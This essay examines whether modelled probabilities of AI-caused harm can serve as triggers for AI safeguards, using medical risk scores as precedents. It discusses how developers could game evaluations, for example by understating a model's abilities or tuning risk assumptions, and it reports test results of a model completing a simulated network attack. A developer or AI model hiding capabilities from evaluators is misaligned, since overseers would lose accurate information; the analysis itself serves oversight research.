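Epic, which supplies electronic health records, released a sepsis risk model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a regression that scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. The University of Michigan's hospital sent an alert when the score reached 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

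In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model sent alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one alert in eight was correct. The model detected sepsis that doctors had not treated with timely antibiotics in only 183 cases, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

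By these counts, the alerts helped only if missing a case was between about 7 and 17 times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to an action probability between about 5% and 12%. Above that range, hospitals would have done better to ignore every alert, and below it, they would have done better to treat every patient as if the alert had gone off.

When researchers tested Epic's sepsis prediction tool, its discrimination was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan article *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but had used billing codes to define sepsis, which the team considered too imprecise. The same score can therefore look good or bad depending on how the outcome is defined. An AI developer would have to decide beforehand what counts as a dangerous model.

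In a later study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) noted that doctors often suspect sepsis before a patient meets the formal criteria. Among the patients who developed sepsis, 85% had a relevant test or treatment ordered by the time they met the criteria. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor was already worried. The researchers therefore measured the model's performance on 77,582 hospital stays with three different cut-off times.

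| Predictions included | Discrimination | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before doctors ordered tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of stays, so the alerts in the last row were no better than picking patients at random. Some of the fall came from having less data early in a stay. But the score of a simpler model that didn't use doctors' orders fell less, from 0.60 to 0.51, which suggests that the predictions of Epic's model partly reflected the doctors' own judgment. A risk model for AI could have the same flaw if its inputs included whether the developer had commissioned expert tests or tightened security, and it would then seem accurate while adding nothing to what the staff already suspected.

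Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. It performed much better than the old one, with a discrimination of 0.82 to 0.92, which fell only slightly when the researchers excluded predictions made after doctors had acted. Yet the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, even though all four had adjusted the model first. A cut-off of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at the site that needed 14. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at these cut-offs did not have sepsis.

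Repeated scoring also makes false alarms accumulate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the new version's discrimination is 0.86 when each hospital stay is counted once but 0.62 when each prediction is counted separately, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. A developer that reassesses an AI model every month should judge the trigger by the number of false alarms over the model's life as well as in a single assessment.

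### The heart-risk equations

In 2013 American cardiologists adopted the Pooled Cohort Equations to decide who should consider a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. *Cardiovascular risk perception in women* describes a study of a multi-ethnic American population in which four of five common scores, including the 2013 equations, overestimated cardiovascular risk by 8–67% in women and 37–154% in men. *Statin Treatment in Specific Patient Groups* reports that nearly half of American adults qualified for a statin under the 2013 guidelines, including up to 87% of men aged 60 to 75.

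A much larger test used patients of Kaiser Permanente in southern California, 7,165 of whom had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. *Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment* reports that the equations overestimated ten-year risk by anywhere from 68% in White women to 125% in Black men. With a 125% overestimate, a predicted risk of 9% corresponds to a true risk of 4%.

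*External validation of pooled cohort equations using systolic blood pressure intervention trial data* (Kuragaichi, Kataoka et al., 2019) suggests several causes. The equations relied on data from the 1990s, and heart disease had since become less common. More people were also taking statins, and some studies may have missed some events. The American Heart Association replaced the equations with PREVENT, which was derived from 3.3 million people in 25 datasets (Khan, Matsushita et al., 2024, *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*). *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown et al., 2024) found that PREVENT was better calibrated than the 2013 equations and ranked people by risk more accurately in a sample representing 172.9 million Americans.

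But the 2013 equations may have been more accurate than they seemed. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (2025) separated people who took statins from people who didn't. Among those who didn't, the 2013 equations came close to the observed risk except in the highest tenth, while PREVENT underestimated it. Part of the apparent overprediction therefore arose because statins had lowered people's risk. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know the patient's risk without it, and a model that fits a partly treated population can underestimate that risk.

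AI safeguards would distort the record in the same way. If developers apply safeguards to the most dangerous AI models and no catastrophe follows, a risk model fitted to the outcomes would assign those AI models a low probability of harm. A trigger should use the probability of harm without the safeguards it would switch on.

### Drift and recalibration

Calibration also changes when a model is used in a new place or conditions change. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* (2026) found that in Chinese men, the 2013 equations overestimated ten-year risk by 34.9% and PREVENT underestimated it by 29.4%, though the two ranked the men almost equally well. The gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change is called calibration drift. Van Calster and colleagues give fertility treatment as an example. European clinics now transfer fewer embryos and freeze them better,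 so an old model's estimates of the chance of a birth may no longer be accurate.

The remedy is to recalibrate the model using recent outcomes. The smallest correction changes only the intercept, which moves every stated risk up or down together. A larger one also changes the slope, and the largest re-estimates every weight. The first two corrections don't change the ranking as long as the slope stays positive. *Recalibration of the ACC/AHA Risk Score in Two Population-Based German Cohorts* reports identical discrimination before and after recalibrating the 2013 equations. Someone who monitored only the ranking would therefore miss this kind of drift.

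Each step needs more observed events than the one before. By a rough calculation from the random variation in counts, eight events are enough to estimate the average ratio of observed to expected events to within about a factor of two, but estimating it to within 20% takes more than 100. The same numbers apply to detecting drift in the average and to correcting the intercept. Estimating the slope requires events among both high-risk and low-risk cases. A precise calibration plot needs the 200 events and 200 non-events mentioned earlier, and re-estimating all the weights takes a relatively large sample, with enough events for every measurement. If 1% of cases have the event, observing 200 events means following 20,000 cases.

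Heart researchers can collect that many within a few years. With no AI catastrophe on record, a developer can't estimate even the ratio for mean calibration. A run of releases without a catastrophe sets only a weak upper limit on the average risk. It would take about 300 such releases to be 95% confident that the average risk per release was below 1%, and about 3,000 to be as confident that it was below 0.1%. Even then, the average would cover older and weaker AI models, many of them released with safeguards, while the trigger depends on the risk from a new and more capable model without them. Probabilities of AI harm therefore have to come from something other than a record of catastrophes.

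## Can the probability of AI-caused harm be modelled well enough to serve as a trigger?

Even without a record of catastrophes, a modeller can break the harm into parts and estimate each one. Some parts can be estimated from existing counts or tests. For example, police forces count ransomware attacks, and evaluators can count how often an AI model breaks into a test network. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to put the thresholds of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on a common scale.

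### Expected harm in parts

Their model starts from attack pathways, such as stealing passwords or holding a large company's data to ransom. For each pathway *j*, the expected harm in a year is

E[*H*ⱼ] = *N*ⱼ × *P*ⱼ × *h*ⱼ

*N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the harm from each success. The modeller estimates this twice, with and without AI, and adds up the differences over all pathways:

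added harm = Σ (E[*H*ⱼ] with AI − E[*H*ⱼ] without AI)

The last step is to multiply by an exposure factor, *s*, that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through an API, where customers send requests to a model on the developer's computers. It is 2 if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

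The chance of success often has several parts. If every stage of an attack must succeed, the stages form an "and" gate, and the modeller multiplies the probabilities of each stage succeeding given that the earlier ones did. If any one of several methods is enough, the methods form an "or" gate. Suppose that a deceptive email gets an attacker into a network 30% of the time and a software flaw does so 20% of the time. If the two are independent, an attacker who can try both gets in with probability 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%. These gates have the same logic as "all of" and "any of" counting rules, but they combine probabilities instead of yes-or-no items.

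### A ransomware example

For ransomware against large companies, Anterola and colleagues assume that criminals without AI make 50,000 attempts a year, that half succeed, and that each success costs $4 million. The baseline harm is therefore $100 billion a year. They then assume that public access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would increase the number of attempts by a tenth, and that 60% of the extra attempts would succeed:

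0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The 60% comes from tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which the model completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network in six of ten trials. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 26% to 88%. That uncertainty alone means the added harm could be between about $5 billion and $18 billion. A simulated network may also be easier or harder to attack than a real one.

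The $12 billion covers only the extra attempts. If the criminals behind the original 50,000 attempts also used the model, and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, they would cause another $20 billion of harm. The general formula allows for this, but the worked figures leave it out.

Anterola and colleagues also estimate the success rate with an "and" gate, in which every stage of the attack must succeed. They give the attacker a 60% chance of getting in, 50% of running malicious code, 70% of gaining wider permissions, 65% of spreading through the network, 90% of collecting data, 85% of getting it out and 80% of doing the final damage. The product is 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% from the simulated attack. Using it would reduce the added harm to $1.7 billion. It is also far below the 50% they assume for criminals without AI, so these figures can't all describe the same kind of attempt.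 They call the gap between 8.4% and 60% an open question. One possible reason is that the stage estimates come from a study of ransomware against smaller firms, while the simulation tests the takeover of a whole network.

### From one pathway to a trigger

Adding up ten such pathways gives $67.9 billion a year of added harm from public access to a model like Mythos Preview. The table shows how the total, in billions of dollars a year, changes with the type of release and the assumed cost of cybercrime without AI.

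| Type of release | If baseline harm is 100 | If baseline harm is 500 | If baseline harm is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public API | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| API with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| API for vetted customers | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Internal use only | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

The columns span the 90% confidence interval of an outside estimate of the world's cybercrime losses. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, but most victims probably never report. Anterola and colleagues use the $1 billion in California's SB 53 as their limit, though they acknowledge that the law applies that figure to a single incident, while they apply it to a year of mostly small crimes.

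Public access exceeds the limit in every column, so the tenfold uncertainty about the baseline doesn't affect that conclusion. The conclusion about vetted customers is much less secure. It depends on exposure factors between 0.001 and 0.09, for which the paper cites no source. If the true factors were just over three times higher, vetted access would also exceed $1 billion at the central baseline. To check the factors, an auditor would need to know how often identity checks accept impostors, how often users get around the filters and how often criminals take over legitimate accounts. Much of this information may not be public.

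The paper describes all its parameters as illustrative priors, meaning starting assumptions that better evidence should replace. The figures for the ten pathways were chosen so that the baseline would add up to $500 billion, so the total isn't evidence that the individual figures are right. The paper also doesn't calculate how uncertainty in all the parameters combines. About 73% of the added harm comes from high-volume crimes such as phishing, where, according to the paper, AI should help defenders most, but the model includes no defensive benefit. Without any added harm from those crimes, the total added harm would still be about $18 billion.

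This reliance on common crimes would make the total a poor trigger. By the same method, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, nearly 50 times the $1 billion limit. Completing six in ten attempts instead of none raises the total by only 36%. The limit would therefore require safeguards for both models, even though only one has the new ability.

Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards when a model's rate of completing the whole simulated attack is distinguishable from zero. This trigger doesn't use the dollar total. The tester must fix the number of trials and the amount of computing in advance, because models complete more steps when given more computing. They prefer this threshold to a success rate of, say, 5% because no model had completed the attack before 2026 and a yes-or-no result is harder to dispute.

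The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run won't set it off. But the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, the type used here, is above zero after even a single success, so in practice the trigger is an "any of" counting rule, which acts if at least one of *n* trials succeeds. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would set it off with a probability of 40% in ten trials and 92% in fifty. The most detailed recent attempt at an expected-harm model therefore still uses a count as its trigger, and the number of trials largely determines how sensitive it is.

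### Why biology has no number yet

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula with deaths in place of dollars, but they give no figures for the number of attempts or the deaths per successful attack. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Language models mostly help with information, while several stages depend on materials or practical skill. In an "and" gate, where every stage must succeed, raising one stage's probability from 50% to 100% can at most double the attack's overall chance of success.

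That is somewhat reassuring, but Anterola and colleagues treat two of the physical stages as "or" gates because an attacker may have several routes through them. Laboratory automation and AI design tools may also be weakening the physical barriers.

The available studies measure different parts of this chain. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes an early RAND exercise in which 45 people planned hypothetical attacks. Teams with a language model and the internet didn't score significantly higher than teams with the internet alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that newer models enabled people with limited training to match or beat experts on biology tasks done on a computer. Neither result shows how likely someone is to be able to complete the physical work.

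In cybersecurity, researchers can correct a wrong estimate when incident data arrive. But there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so researchers can't observe the number of attempts, the success rate or the harm. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe a trigger that they can't yet apply, and nobody has published the estimates it would need. The trigger would take effect if simulations based on experts' estimates showed that AI multiplied the chance of a successful attack by a set factor, perhaps two, with most of the increase coming from the physical stages.

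### A speed test for AI research

Anterola and colleagues don't estimate expected harm from automated AI research. Such research has no historical precedent, and it has no single pathway to harm because faster progress could worsen every other danger. They instead propose a trigger that applies when, over at least three months, AI progress is at least five times faster than its past trend.

This wording is adapted from the companies' thresholds. Doubling the pace for a year, as in Anthropic's policy, produces 12 months of progress beyond the trend. Five times the pace for three months, one reading of OpenAI's "several months", also produces 12 extra months. The paper uses the faster version because reaching it requires a more advanced model, so all three companies should be able to accept it as a minimum.

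They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. If a developer's model scores *C*₁ at time *t*₁ and a later one scores *C*₂ at time *t*₂, the trigger acts when

(*C*₂ − *C*₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁) ≥ 5 × the past rate

On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161, compared with 145 for a model released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the past rate of 16, which would not have been enough to set off the trigger. Even so, the same gain would have taken about seven months longer at the past rate.

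Applying this test doesn't require estimating the probability of catastrophe or deciding whether AI caused the speed-up. The paper argues that very fast progress may justify safeguards whatever its cause. But like OpenAI's speed-up condition, the test measures past progress, because a new model's score reflects research done before that model could help.

### How a test score becomes a probability

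Anterola and colleagues follow a method that Murray, Barrett and colleagues set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), written at the research group SaferAI. It has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, the categories they considered give 560 combinations, far too many to model.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success at each stage and the damage.
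3. Estimate these parameters without AI, from past incidents where possible.
4. Choose indicators of an AI model's ability, usually benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each parameter would change as that ability increased.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

The fifth step connects test scores to harm. The researchers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each one, the experts imagine an AI model that solves that task and all easier ones more than nine times in ten, but usually fails at harder ones. They then estimate a probability, such as the chance that a criminal group with full access to the model could write a certain kind of malware. Joining these estimates gives a curve from which anyone can read a probability for a new AI model as soon as it has a score. A trigger would need this speed, because asking the experts again for every release would take too long.

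The curve stops being useful once models can solve nearly all of the benchmark's tasks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) demonstrated the approach with Cybench, a set of hacking-competition tasks, and suggested that its results could give indicative probabilities for future AI models. By July 2026 the best score on Cybench was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues excluded it because its scores no longer distinguished between strong models. The curve gives no risk estimate for a model that solves every task, so experts have to repeat the elicitation with a harder benchmark.

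Murray and colleagues collect the estimates with a procedure called IDEA. Each expert first answers alone, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The group then discusses the answers, the experts can revise them, and the researchers combine the revised answers. In each round of the simulation, the computer picks one expert and draws all the parameters from that person's ranges, so that one expert's high estimates aren't mixed with another's low ones. Thousands of rounds produce a distribution, which a developer could use to find, for example, the probability that damage exceeds $1 billion in a year.

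One scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited to join the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), took part. The researchers produced most of the thousands of estimates with a language model that played five invented experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

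Murray and colleagues tested parts of this process. They altered three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a human reviewer, who objected to all three. Their simulated experts gave similar answers when two different benchmarks were used to describe the same AI models' ability. The simulated experts' answers also closely matched those of one of two human groups. These checks show that reviewers can catch large errors and that the method is fairly consistent, but not that the estimates are right, because human and simulated experts could share the same mistake.

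The paper also predicts that the method will underestimate risk when a few extreme events cause most of the harm, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average, not the full spread of outcomes. It recommends modelling such events separately. This underestimation is a serious limitation for a safeguard trigger, whose main purpose is to prevent rare catastrophes.

### What experts expect, and how well they have done

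In a 2025 study of biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the median expert's estimate of the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths.

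| Scenario for 2028 | Annual chance |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of experts on a test of virology problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are measures against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals. By these estimates, the safeguards and the screening together would remove about 90% of the added risk. An AI developer doesn't control the screening, so it can't credit the whole reduction to its own safeguards.

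The experts were badly wrong about timing. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median participant expected AI to match the virology team only after 2030. When the researchers ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

A developer that took the conditional estimate literally would have raised its risk estimate fivefold that month. But when the institute surveyed another 77 people after August 2025, their median estimate of the chance of a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the two panels had different members and the second question also counted outbreaks costing $1 trillion. Still, it is a reason not to base a trigger on what experts say they would believe if a test result arrived.

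The second panel also predicted the outcome of a randomised trial, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus, some using only the internet and others also using language models.

| Share completing all three main tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
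|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant. The trial used AI models from mid-2025, so it can't show what current ones would do. But it tested the experts' estimates of how much AI helped at the time, and the people who knew most about virology gave the least accurate estimates.

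When 65 of the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of outbreak risk fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. They put the risk at 0.7% when asked to suppose that a repeat of the study found 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without it. They treat laboratory skill as evidence about epidemics, but a fivefold increase in the success rate roughly doubled their original estimate.

Forecasts of AI progress itself are easier to score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people who made predictions for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. They expected 62% on Cybench, where the result was 82%. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did, though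 a single event can't prove that they were badly calibrated.

Forecasts were less accurate in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI models later made on four benchmarks, while experts gave it 24.6%. The four questions provide less evidence than four independent tests would, because unexpectedly fast AI progress would make the forecasts on all of them inaccurate.

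These forecasters underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks, while the laboratory panel overestimated what novices could do with it. Recalibrating every estimate in the same direction would therefore correct one kind of error and worsen the other.

### Which estimates can be checked

The parts of an expected-harm model differ greatly in how soon anyone could discover that they were wrong.

| Estimate | Source of outcomes | Can its calibration be checked? |
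|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores a year ahead | New models every few months | Yes |
| Success in a simulated cyberattack | Repeated trials | Yes, for the simulation |
| Novices' success in a laboratory | Randomised trials | Yes, but slowly |
| Number and cost of cyberattacks | Incident reports and surveys | Partly |
| Share of misuse that safeguards stop | Audits | Not yet |
| Annual chance of a catastrophe | None so far | No |

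AI risk models could gain a track record soonest in the fourth row. Murray and colleagues report that one of their models predicts many more ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can solve nearly all of BountyBench, another cybersecurity benchmark. They expect the rise to be large enough for security firms to notice. Someone should revise the model if no such rise appears, but the cause of a rise may be hard to establish because AI ability and the number of attacks are both changing quickly.

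For the last row, even a ten-year wait would do little to show which estimate is right. The chance of seeing no catastrophic epidemic in that time is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and still 86% if it is 1.5%.

### A rough number or a false one?

Supporters of explicit estimates can point out that developers rely on a number even when they refuse to state one. A developer that releases a model without stronger safeguards acts as if the danger is below its action probability, whether or not it has worked out either figure. Murray and colleagues add that a forecast that damage will rise tenfold can turn out to be wrong, which is hardly possible for one that says "significantly". People can also see where they disagree when they write their numbers down. Anterola and colleagues found the sevenfold gap between their two success rates only because they had written down both.

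A rough estimate also lets a developer work out how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the effect of AI that helps ten more science graduates in every hundred to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this increase to 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Suppose that safeguards cost $500 million a year and remove half of this added risk. They would be worth having unless the estimate was more than 100 times too high, so even someone who thinks the estimate is poor could accept that conclusion.

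One argument against using a modelled probability as a trigger is that a single figure can hide wide disagreement. The second panel's median forecast was 0.3%, but a quarter of forecasts were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, a 200-fold range. There is also no good way to choose between the forecasters by their track records, because accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. The best argument for numbers, that events can prove them wrong, fails for catastrophes because no outcome will arrive in time. Once a law or company policy compares such a figure with a limit, people may treat it as a measurement, even though a different choice of experts or exposure factors could have put it on the other side of the limit. The model's list of scenarios may also draw attention away from attacks that nobody thought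 to include.

The objection is strongest when the limit lies inside the range of plausible estimates. With an action probability of 0.2% a year, a quarter of that panel's estimates would be far below the limit and more than half above it, so deciding by the median would hide the disagreement. But for public access to a model like Mythos Preview, the estimated harm exceeds $1 billion across the whole range of baselines, so a rough number is good enough to support a decision, provided that the other assumptions aren't wrong by more than the remaining margin.

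An explicit estimate is therefore worth making, with its full range, but for catastrophic harm it isn't yet reliable enough to trigger safeguards by itself. For now, it is better used to help people decide where to put capability thresholds, which is how Anterola and colleagues use theirs.

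## Which kind of trigger is easier to game?

A developer that models its own risk chooses the scenarios, the experts and the method of combining the experts' answers, while one that counts passed tests chooses the tests and runs them. Both have a reason to prefer a reassuring result, and there are four ways to get one.

| Route | Under a count | Under a risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the inputs | Nudge a score just below its pass mark, which removes a whole item | Lower any score, which reduces the estimate a little |
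| Choosing the tests | Leave out a test that the model would pass | Leave out a scenario, or pick experts who give low estimates |
| Moving the threshold | Raise the required count or a pass mark | Raise the limit on risk |
| Reinterpreting a borderline result | Dispute whether the model meets a vaguely worded item | Pick the lowest plausible value for an uncertain input |

In the earlier example of five tests with a pass mark of 50, suppose an AI model scores 51 on three tests and 30 on the other two. Under a rule of "at least three of five", taking two points off one of the 51s switches the trigger off, though it lowers the average of the five scores by only 0.4. A small change in score can affect a counting rule at any test's pass mark, but it can switch off a risk model's trigger only when the model's estimate is close to its limit.

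Weak testing across the board makes both triggers less reliable. If poor methods take five points off every score, "at least three of five" catches 78% of dangerous models instead of 94%, and a rule that acts on an average above 50 catches 82% instead of 97%. A risk model that converted the five scores into a probability would understate the odds of danger about 32-fold. A count's sensitivity also falls, from 94% to 82%, if a developer runs only four tests and still requires three passes.

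Outsiders can at least see when a developer changes a published count from three to four or drops a test. Changes to a risk model are easier to hide, because a developer can leave the limit alone and adjust one of dozens of assumptions, such as how often identity checks stop criminals. Each new value may be defensible by itself.

### Livers, waiting rooms and diagnoses

Until early 2002, an American hospital could move a patient with chronic liver disease up the transplant waiting list by putting the patient in intensive care. The hospital seeking the liver decided whether its patient met this yes-or-no criterion. In *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, Snyder (2010) found that hospitals used intensive care less for these patients once it stopped affecting priority. Use fell most where several transplant centres competed for the same livers, and Snyder found no sign that the patients had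 become healthier.

The replacement was a risk model called MELD, which researchers had fitted to patients' survival. It uses three blood measurements:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin builds up when the liver fails, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. In *Model for end-stage liver disease (MELD) and allocation of donor livers*, Wiesner and colleagues (2003) tested the score on 3,437 patients. Within three months, 1.9% of those scoring below 9 had died, compared with 71.3% of those scoring 40 or more. MELD left less room for opinion than an older score that relied partly on doctors' impressions, and it also predicted deaths better, with a discrimination of 0.83 against 0.76.

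Germany adopted MELD in 2006, and in 2012 investigators found that doctors at several hospitals had falsified patients' data. Some had reported dialysis that never took place. MELD treats a patient on dialysis as having a creatinine of 4, the highest value it accepts. For someone whose real value was 1, a false report therefore adds 9.57 × ln 4, or 13 points, on a scale from 6 to 40. Leipzig's university hospital announced in 2013 that its doctors had falsely recorded 37 patients as on dialysis. The number of deceased organ donors in Germany fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013, probably in part because people had lost trust in the system.

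Using laboratory values didn't stop the gaming. But while an American doctor who sent a patient to intensive care could always say that the patient needed it, a German doctor gaming the laboratory values had to write down something false, which an auditor could compare with the dialysis records.

The government set a simpler target for England's emergency departments, expecting them from 2004 to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all patients within four hours. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes hospitals that brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance, and others that kept patients waiting in ambulances outside so that the four hours would start later. Many patients also left the department just before the four hours were up.

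Yet the target seems to have saved lives. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the size of that cluster just before the limit to estimate that the target cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. Hospitals admitted more people than they otherwise would have, which raised costs, but deaths fell by 14%. Evidence that people game a trigger is therefore not enough to show that removing it would improve outcomes.

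Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, shows how insurers can game a statistical model without lying. It pays private insurers more for sicker members. A regression predicts each person's costs from age, sex and the diagnoses that doctors recorded the year before. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, compared counties' average risk scores as the share of people with private plans changed. A county's average score rose with the private share, although switching insurers alone should not have changed it. They estimated that the same person's score was 6% to 16% higher in a private plan than in ordinary Medicare.

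Many of the extra diagnoses may be genuine. But statisticians fitted the model to patients in ordinary Medicare, whose doctors had little reason to record every condition, so the model overestimates the cost of patients with more thorough records. The calibration failed because insurers had changed the inputs.

Medicare now reduces every private insurer's scores by the same percentage, 5.9% in recent years. If an insurer inflates its scores by 16%, they are still 9% too high after the reduction, while the scores of an insurer that doesn't inflate them end up 6% too low. A regulator that raised every AI developer's risk estimate by a fixed amount would likewise penalise careful developers.

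Transplant doctors and insurers gained from making patients look sicker, whereas an AI developer gains from making a model look weaker. Understating a model's abilities is harder to catch, because an auditor can check an inflated diagnosis in the records but has no record of an ability that nobody tried hard to find.

### When crossing a threshold costs too much

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped devise if-then commitments, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite that became version 3.0 of its policy. He argued that the old version had put pressure on the company's risk assessments. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross its upper thresholds within two years. Those thresholds seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers, and he saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years. Finding that a model had crossed them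 would have hurt the company badly and, he believed, done the public little good, because competitors would have carried on. He therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the abilities described in the thresholds or that the safeguards were on track.

Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable findings, so his account is evidence of a motive but not of a false result. The evidence is still unusually direct, because he worked on the assessments and supports the company.

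The action probability, the cost of a response divided by the harm it would prevent, supports part of his argument. If filters and a pause would each prevent $10 billion of harm, filters costing $100 million are worth having once danger is 1% likely, but a pause costing $5 billion is worth it only once danger is 50% likely. A policy that demands the pause whenever the company can't rule out danger will often demand it too early, at least by the company's own estimates. Staff will then look for reasons to say that the threshold is still some way off.

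Critics reply that the protection came from the requirement to pause. Without it, a company can report candidly that its model is dangerous and then release it. Some also fear that without a fixed threshold, danger will rise gradually, with no clear point at which to act. Others object that staff had described the old policy as binding, and that people relied on this when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it. Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy, but a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep gives little protection in the cases where it is most needed.

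The critics have the stronger argument here. When hospitals gamed intensive-care status, the transplant authorities changed the measure and kept giving priority to the sickest patients. If the prospect of a pause distorts a company's findings, the equivalent step is to have someone else make them. The case for dropping the pause therefore has to rest on competition, the other reason Anthropic gave.

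Karnofsky's experience also suggests that a trigger works better when the safeguards it requires are achievable. He credits the old policy with pushing Anthropic to build much stronger defences against jailbreaks, which was demanding but within its staff's reach. The staff could not see how to stop state-backed thieves, and that requirement mostly created pressure to avoid finding that the trigger had been met.

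### The automated-research threshold

In October 2024, Anthropic first set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, in version 2.0 of its policy. It split the threshold into two levels in March 2025. The wording has changed three times since.

| Version | What crosses the threshold | Normal pace for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | Lower level: a model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Upper level: a year brings two years' progress | Average from early 2018 to early 2024 |
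| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years' progress into one | 2018–2024 |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all research staff, or the pace doubles, plausibly because of automation, and the trend "could lead" to more acceleration | The pace expected without significant help from AI |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but more acceleration now "seems likely" | Both that expected pace and the fastest sustained pace seen without significant AI help |

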